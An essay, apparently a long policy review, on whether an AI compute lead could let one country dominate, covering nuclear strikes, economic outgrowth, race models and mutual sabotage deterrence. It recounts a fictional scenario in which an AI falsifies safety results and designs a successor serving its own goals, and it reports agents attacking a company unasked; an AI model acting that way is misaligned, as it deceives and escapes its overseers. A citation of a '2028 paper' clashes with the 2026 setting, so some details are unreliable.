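Rivals would find it harder to notice that a country had become better at analyzing intelligence it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take seriously the possibility that, if takeoff were fast enough, the leader might suddenly be able to find weapons that had been safe a few months earlier, without the other side knowing. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI on areas such as intelligence analysis and planning, so the United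 States, if it led, would already have some experience. But armed forces take time to test a new capability and learn to trust it, especially one they can't try out beforehand. A disarming strike within months of a breakthrough is hard to rule out, though a president would have to be willing to take an extraordinary gamble.

Compute can supply the analysis and much of the engineering, but it can't put the satellites in orbit or let the leader check the AI's assessment of a rival's most secret systems.

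### Dominance below the nuclear level

A country that could threaten nuclear attack without fearing serious retaliation would have a strategic monopoly. A country can also be dominant below the nuclear level, with better conventional forces, more capable hackers and a much larger economy, while its rival keeps the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In some respects the United States already has this kind of dominance over Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth as large. The United States and South Korea together produce roughly a thousand times as much as North Korea. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea does what the United States wants on the issues it cares about most.

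Winter-Levy explains this by distinguishing the balance of power from the balance of nerves. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the one that cares more about the issue and will run more risk often gets its way. A rival is likely to care most about its territory and the survival of its government, which a country seeking world domination would have to threaten.

Dominance below the nuclear level could still weaken a rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while its AI systems spread propaganda and secretly damage the rival's industry. Nobody knows in advance which demand would be one too many, because the rival might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation.

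The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that what it does with that time depends on its own AI. It argues that America probably couldn't disarm China, which could use its AI to repair its deterrent and automate its industry. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it could collapse like the Soviet Union, which fell partly because it couldn't afford the arms race. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on trade. America's AI lead is therefore most useful against countries that are already far behind, but world domination requires beating the strongest rival, over which the lead is smallest.

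The size of a decisive lead also depends on how much damage the leader will accept. The essay's author suggests in the discussion below it that a democratic government would want near certainty before striking, while a dictatorship might settle for less. An AI acting for itself might settle for much less. It could restore itself from backups after a war, so it might not mind losing 99% of its own side.

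### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could end up producing almost all of the world's output. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

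The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grows at a rate g and everyone else grows at a lower rate h, then:

years to reach half = ln(others' output ÷ leader's output) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))

The rest of the world starts with three times America's output, so the numerator is ln 3, or about 1.1. America would take exactly three times as long to grow from a quarter of world output to 90% as to grow from a quarter to half.

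| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.8 | 11 |

A brief lead makes little difference at most of these growth rates. Suppose America grows at 30% a year for seven months while everyone else stays at 3%, and then the others start growing at 30% too. America's share of world output rises from 25% to less than 28% and stays there. If it grew at 100% a year during those seven months, its share would reach 33%. To pass half of world output before the others caught up, it would have to double its output about every four months.

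Davidson's argument doesn't require the leader to stay ahead in technology, because he thinks growth itself could accelerate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. He illustrates this with an equation in which larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its current output, with the same constant for all. One country starts with 60% of world output and initially grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world trades as a single economy and initially grows at 4%. The leader's share is 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Shortly after that, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so some physical limit would have to intervene.

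By the same equation, a country that starts with 25% of world output falls further behind if the others trade with one another, because together they form the larger economy. It therefore has to reach half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. Davidson thinks America could do this, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share can't grow eightfold from 25%, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's did, its share would reach 73%, close to his figure of about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start outgrowing the rest of the world immediately.

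They would have to trade less with the rest of the world, which would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. In an economy that doubled every year, output would take about 19 months to recover.

Davidson worries more that other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented, and AI could make this happen faster. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services to places with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside America. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots, and the robots and the factories that build the next ones are then in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would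 have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks such a ban is more likely if a bloc of democracies wanted to exclude authoritarian countries, or if a small group had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying during an intelligence explosion, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and spies would have no people to recruit. That could protect software and research, but it would do less to protect robots and chips, which customers can take apart.

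Compute supplies thinking, but an economy also needs machines, buildings, energy and, at least at first, human labor. Davidson considers whether these needs would stop a single company from outgrowing the rest of the world. The company in his example has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in nine months. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, so the company would need almost nine years. He has since become more optimistic about the company's chances, because AI that had already gone through a software explosion might build things much faster.

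Without new resources, even a country with 90% of the world's output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would catch up. A country that got far enough ahead could try to make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest could become far richer than everyone who stayed behind. Davidson isn't sure, though, that a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 60% of these resources.

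Economic growth could let a country afford a missile defence that is unaffordable today, though growth alone would not disarm a nuclear rival. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, a country needs ten times its rival's output to buy one interceptor for every rival missile while spending the same share of its income as the rival spends on missiles. A country that started level with its rival and grew at 30% a year against the rival's 3% would reach ten times its output in about ten years.

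## Does a lead buy time for safety?

A country that can't disarm or outgrow its rivals could still use an AI lead to slow its own development. During an intelligence explosion, a developer has to keep deciding whether to trust systems that are becoming more capable than the people checking them. A developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop and check.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says that a leader could "cash in" parts of its lead by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks a two-year lead leaves room for this. With a two-month lead, he expects fear of China to keep the United States from pausing during its own intelligence explosion. Anthropic agrees in its 2028 paper that a neck-and-neck race discourages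 caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months on safety. He wanted export controls to create that margin, but admitted that the effort might be futile.

### What a six-month delay costs

The table uses the earlier two-country example, in which the leader has ten times the follower's compute. It shows how much of the lead remains after a six-month delay, and how much remains if the leader keeps going but uses part of its compute for safety throughout.

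| | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead if the leader spends nothing on safety | 4.1 months | 16.4 months |
| Lead after a six-month delay | none (the follower finishes 1.9 months earlier) | 10.4 months |
| Lead if half the compute goes to safety | 3.3 months | 13.3 months |
| Lead if 80% of the compute goes to safety | 1.8 months | 7.0 months |

In the slower takeoff, the leader can delay and stay ahead, but the follower's software keeps improving in the meantime. The leader therefore finishes with software about 20 times as efficient as the follower's instead of 112 times. Spies also get another six months. If they succeed once every two years on average, the chance of a theft before the leader finishes rises from 27% to 43%.

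Giving up compute shortens the lead much less, because research speed in this example rises only with the square root of compute. A leader that devotes half its compute to safety loses about a fifth of its lead in either takeoff. How much this improves safety depends on who can do the work. Automated researchers could use the extra compute, but people who have to read the results, argue about them and wait for slow tests mostly need time. They would have less than three months in the faster takeoff.

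Safety research might speed up along with everything else. If takeoff and safety research are both four times as fast, six months of safety work takes six weeks, and the leader has about 2.6 months of its 4.1-month lead left. A short lead in a fast takeoff may therefore still be useful, but its value depends on trusting AI systems to do much of the research meant to make AI trustworthy.

### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

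*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings that depend on whether the leading company uses its lead to slow down. That company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, automates AI research. Its researchers then find signs that its newest system has been falsifying safety results and is designing a successor to serve the system's own goals. The best Chinese company is about two months behind.

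In the "race" ending, the officials and executives in charge carry on because they fear losing their two-month lead, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut the system down and rebuild from an older one whose reasoning people can follow. OpenBrain is able to stop because the US government makes other American companies sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Both endings are fictional, so they illustrate Aschenbrenner's argument but don't test it. Even in the better ending, a small committee controls superintelligence.

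The group's real-world recommendation relies much less on a lead. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo compared this deal, Plan A, with the alternatives. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to slow down while staying ahead of China, which he thinks would gain only a few months because the lead is about six months. Plan B is to also slow China against its will, through strict export controls or, at the extreme, sabotage and military strikes. Plan S is to shut down AI development.

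Plan A controls the speed of AI progress mainly by controlling chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. Some of these data centres only serve customers, and the connections between their chips are too slow for efficient training. The others do research and training, and publish everything they do.

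Companies can then train more capable models only up to a ceiling, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. The systems stay in secure data centres in case they are not yet trustworthy.

Limiting chips can slow AI progress only if progress depends on them. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. But the model assumes that better methods come from having more compute, which people who believe in a software explosion dispute. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, which is close to the square-root rule in the two-country example.

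The growth in compute during the deal would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. After several years, the world might have 100 times as much compute as when the deal began, so research could go ten times as fast. If going from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year with the original compute, it would then take about five weeks. Plan A therefore requires both countries to build new data centres in a way that allows them to be destroyed if the deal ends, which would return everyone to roughly their original compute.

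Hidden chips set another time limit. Under Kokotajlo's rule, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would do research about one-eighth as fast as a project with all of them. The group estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and methods will shorten that time, and arms control agreements often don't last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

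Aschenbrenner doubts that a deal like this could hold. When the Americans and Soviets cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. A cheater could gain far more from breaking an AI deal if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive. He would wait until America was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Plan A would offer a deal earlier, while China still has enough to gain from a tie to accept inspections. Both would bargain with an American lead, but Plan A would then give up much of it by publishing all research, which helps everyone else catch up.

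### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects caution. Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

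A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice is:

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (at most 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 1. The second team would rather win recklessly than lose, so it takes no precautions. The leader can then choose a safety level of only 0.25 without falling behind, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the second team is less desperate to win, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 and still stay ahead. Doubling the lead instead of halving enmity would make the race safer by the same amount.

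The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead permits more caution. At an enmity of 1, the leader spends its whole lead on safety, because winning narrowly is worth as much as winning by a wide margin. A real government might want to use some of the lead to gain military superiority, which would leave less time for safety.

We can convert the formula into months by assuming how long a delay it would take to make the AI completely safe. The table uses an enmity of 1 and assumes that risk falls at a constant rate during the delay.

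| Delay needed for complete safety | Chance of disaster with a 2-month lead | With a 4-month lead | With a 16-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 months | 89% | 78% | 11% | 0% |
| 10 years | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |

A two-year lead is much better than a two-month lead if the safety problem takes about a year to solve. If it takes a decade, either lead leaves the world in great danger, and the effort that goes into extending the lead from two months to two years might do more good if it went towards an agreement.

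More information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two bitter rivals each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. Cutting precautions would only help in a close race, and neither knows whether the race is close. If each learns only its own capability, the weaker one has a reason to cut precautions, and the average risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is 42%, because the teams cut precautions whenever they see that the race is close. Races in which one team is far ahead don't offset this, because that team can't be more than completely safe.

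This result may not count against Plan A, even though the plan would make all research public, because inspectors who can see everything can also enforce a common ceiling. The teams in the model have no way to agree on one.

Extra competitors also increase the risk. If the teams still have no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. A country's leading developer may therefore feel more pressure from another company at home than from a foreign rival. A national compute lead over China does little to relieve this domestic pressure unless the government coordinates its own companies.

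### Do the reasons for racing defeat the race?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), arguing that if the beliefs motivating an American race to superintelligence are true, the race defeats its own purpose. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally.

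If both are true, China has strong reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival, so the race could start the war that America is racing to win. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power is also very dangerous if its makers lose control of it, and racing gives them less time to prevent that. If they keep control, whoever commands the system might be able to ignore courts, elections and the legislature, and America could lose the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

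Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did.

Suppose a country values dominance at 100, safely sharing the technology at 50, and both defeat and loss of control at 0. If racing against a rival that holds back carries a 30% risk of losing control, racing is worth 70 and restraint is worth 50, so the country races. If the risk is 60%, racing is worth 40, and the country prefers restraint as long as it can trust its rival to hold back too. The argument for restraint therefore depends on how risky racing is, and a government that puts the risk at 5% won't be persuaded.

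Aschenbrenner could reply that he wants a lead so large that it ends the race. That would help with the danger of losing control, since an unhurried leader can be careful, but not with the danger of war. A rival that sees itself falling hopelessly behind has more reason to attack, and a leader that slows down gives it more time to do so. The objection is much weaker against someone who wants a modest lead and doesn't believe in decisive advantage, but that person also has less reason to sacrifice much for the lead.

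A newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute covers the case where a leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the follower in this model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. Chip controls could still keep it from winning the sprint, but if they don't, the pause only means that the follower takes the risk instead of the leader.

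### Would the leader stop?

Amodei called for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how dangerous ones would behave, but he says an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

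Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and says this need not sacrifice the American lead. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also concedes that the lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down by themselves. The New Indian Express complains that he asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, through chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. These requests are compatible if the controls work. Without the controls, Amodei's extra year or two would be longer than the lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

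In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, no incident forced the delay, and the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on more capable ones.

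Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. So at least one company near the front was willing to give up some time without a deal, though its competitors didn't have to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it doesn't always.

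Delaying a model's training does not delay takeoff by the same amount. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. Because research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If companies kept to the 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a seven-month lead, the US could accept these delays and stay ahead even if China didn't slow down at all.

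Ordinary safety rules would shorten a lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that requirements to test models, publish safety policies and report dangers add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. At 2%, a tenfold compute advantage shrinks to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the rules shorten the lead by about three to six days.

China might also slow down if America does, because Chinese companies copy so much. ChinaTalk considers American companies holding back new models for another six months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Limiting the compute that American companies use for research would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is optimistic for another reason. He argues that America's real advantage is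 having about nine times China's compute, which it keeps while it slows down and which becomes more useful as AI does more of the work. He acknowledges that China might pool its chips, or that the export controls might fail.

These arguments make a slowdown of some months look acceptable. But Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead America has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down too.

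## Would rivals let the leader finish?

China could also try to slow America down. If its leaders believe that superintelligence will let one country dominate all the others, they have good reason to stop that country before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman argued that the belief that makes a lead seem worth almost any sacrifice also makes it dangerous to have one.

Suppose a government values independence at 100, domination by a rival at 0 and a major war at −300. It can wait or attack the rival's AI project, which always stops the project but may start a war. If it thinks waiting carries an 80% chance of domination, it should attack whenever the risk of war is below 20%. If it puts that chance at 10%, it should attack only if the risk of war is below 2.5%.

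Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter as much as its actual capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists the conditions that would tempt a state to attack. A later version of their RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AI will be very powerful. The newsletter Import AI points out that this puts AI experts in an awkward position, because telling governments how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

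Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres. They also expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan ends in war, because most advanced chips come from there.

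History offers some support for both views. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites both to show how far fear of a rising rival can go, but neither attack happened. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known case of actual sabotage, was used against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

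### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that governments can turn this into a stable form of deterrence, which they call MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

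Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme in 2024 to reach AGI first. The three object that satellites could easily spot the facility, that rivals could attack it, and that many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. They expect China to act before the project is finished. They think Beijing would treat the attempt as a severe escalation even if the United States kept control of the AI and failed to invent any decisive weapon.

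A rival would have reason to object whether or not the project went well, because a leader that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can threaten the rival's survival. Better safety research reduces only the first danger. An American president might be reassured to hear that the chance of losing control had fallen from 50% to 5%, but a Chinese leader who expected America to use its AI for domination would not.

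Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter what they call intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to a loss of control, but that the prospect of lasting dominance could still tempt a government to start one.

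Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt sabotage and physical attacks on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities, which might include threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a warning on a lower step for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them, and agree not to fortify them. The model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

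MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which relies on the fear of retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth attempting:

minimum value of victory = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

In this formula, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses by making the attempt. More certain and more damaging retaliation makes everyone safer, because victory must then be worth more to justify a strike. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, victory must be worth at least 1,020 when π is 50% and at least 100,000 when π is 1%.

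In the same model's AI race, the loser can't retaliate. It gets nothing if the winner keeps control of its AI, and it suffers the full disaster if the winner doesn't. If the risk of disaster is the same whoever finishes first, a country faces that risk whether it races or waits, so even a much worse disaster gives it no reason to wait. MAIM adds a third option, which is to stop the other side.

### What chips are for under MAIM

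Under MAIM, trying to win with a compute lead is futile, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to have plenty of chips. They expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI, because many AI agents together can do the work of a skilled workforce. They want America to manufacture advanced chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the country's supply.

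They also want to keep chips away from terrorist groups and small hostile states, much as governments restrict enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale of high-end chips, officials would check in person that the chips were at their recorded locations, and the chips could transmit which country they were in. These measures would probably delay dangerous groups more than stop them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, so that steadily more actors find it worth acquiring.

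A rival can't easily tell these uses from a bid for dominance, because the chips that run an economy's AI agents can also run automated researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. If so, the United States would gain nothing by widening its lead beyond what China will tolerate, and the attempt might provoke an attack. Anthropic's hope of having 11 times China's compute looks riskier on this view than it does in Anthropic's own paper. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for stricter export controls, and gives the example of a shipment smuggled to China through Singapore. Under its proposals, the United States could keep its compute lead but should stop expecting to turn it into control over everyone else.

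### Could a rival see a recursion coming?

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows what the project is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms are harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because its makers had used far less hardware than American companies did. A rival would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies that work on frontier models, many at several sites. Spying can also cause trouble, because the information an agency needs to judge a rival's progress is often enough to copy it.

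A state might therefore miss a real recursion or attack a harmless project. Suppose one in 20 of the projects that an intelligence agency watches is a real recursion, and the agency raises the alarm for 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Arnold also fears that each side might strike first because it expects the other to. A state might then attack without believing that its rival was close to superintelligence.

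Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposals would reduce the problem, because inspections would give both sides better information and a state with weak evidence could start with a mild response. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who would rather race, but it doesn't show that MAIM would be stable, since the inspections don't exist yet. Even a mild response to a false alarm could lead the other side to hide its work, making the next alarm less reliable.

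David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence requires that a country cannot do the forbidden thing without visibly crossing a line. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government could always take one more small step and deny that it had crossed anything. Abecassis also thinks a recursion might be over before a rival could respond. He finds the plan for inspections circular, because a state would demand them by threatening sabotage, but it would already need to know what the other side was doing to make that threat.

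Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. For example, American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. If a state misjudges what its rival will tolerate, it will learn of its mistake from the rival's first mild act of sabotage.

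The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a blackout, but a recursion may have no obvious beginning. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, under human supervision. That is clearly not a recursion as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it, but it's hard to say whether 60% or 90% would be close enough for China to act. American companies at least publish some of these figures, which a government-run project probably would not do.

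Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Other countries could then see a violation years before it became dangerous, but everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a while. The line would also forbid most of what makes up a compute lead, so the country with more chips would give up more.

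### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade a country to halt its AI project. They argue that a country whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would have lost by halting the project itself, so it may as well continue.

A country may pursue dominance even if rivals will probably sabotage its project. Suppose the project costs 1, dominance is worth 100, and sabotage stops the project 95% of the time. Trying has an expected value of 5 − 1 = 4 and not trying has a value of 0, so the country tries. To deter it, rivals must either make sabotage more than 99% reliable or add a penalty worth a little over 4 whenever they catch it. Such a penalty would mean hurting the country in other ways, which is the most dangerous part of the escalation ladder. Abecassis similarly thinks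 sabotage could delay a project but rarely end it, so MAIM would come to depend on threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could help even if it failed to stop a determined country. That country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, everyone would know what it wanted. They don't think any state would actually continue under these pressures. However, a more reliable warning would help little if a missile strike were the only response left.

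Abecassis may underestimate how much a delay could help a rival. America's lead is only about seven months, so a rival that delayed an American project by that long would catch up without having to end the project. But causing so long a delay would be hard. The table uses the earlier two-country example, in which the leader has ten times the follower's compute. It assumes that an attack destroys some of the leader's chips when takeoff begins and that neither country adds chips afterward.

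| Share of the leader's chips destroyed | Lead left in the faster takeoff | Lead left in the slower takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1 months | 16.4 months |
| 11% | 4.0 months | 16.0 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 90% | none | none |

The 11% in the second row is Abecassis's figure for the share of vulnerable Iranian centrifuges that Stuxnet probably damaged. Sabotage on that scale would hardly affect the race. A large compute lead is hard to eliminate by bombing, since the follower would have to destroy nine-tenths of the leader's chips to draw level. An attack could cause a longer delay for the same damage if it made the leader distrust its own models. In the war games Abecassis describes, both sides often sabotaged each other and both kept going, but more slowly.

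Sabotage could also escalate. The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warn that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China would risk an attack. In 2018 the US government announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be far more provocative. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination to avoid escalation.

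Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country trying to dominate the world is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney are describing current norms, under which training a model is ordinary business and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Those norms may change, but they would have very little time to do so during a fast takeoff.

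### Fast enough to fear, slow enough to stop

In an April 2025 essay, Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that any country would pull far enough ahead to frighten its rivals. They saw steady progress, with China only about six months behind and able to steal American models if it wanted to. If that continues, no country gains a decisive advantage and rivals have nothing to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive AI improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing the leader's model is a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the capability gap without destroying anything.

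MAIM therefore works only if takeoff is strong enough to frighten the follower but slow enough to give it time to respond. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions. To check this with the two-country example, suppose a rival needs three months from the start of takeoff to notice it, decide how to respond and act.

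| | Leader finishes takeoff after | Leader's software advantage on finishing | Time left when the rival acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the compute, faster takeoff | 1.9 months | 112 times | none |
| Ten times the compute, slower takeoff | 7.6 months | 112 times | 4.6 months |
| Equal compute, three-month head start, faster takeoff | 6 months | 32 times | 3 months |
| Equal compute, three-month head start, slower takeoff | 24 months | 2.4 times | 21 months |

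Preventive action is most plausible in the two middle cases. In the first case, the rival has a strong reason to act but no time to do it. In the last, it has plenty of time but may not think a 2.4-fold software advantage justifies a war.

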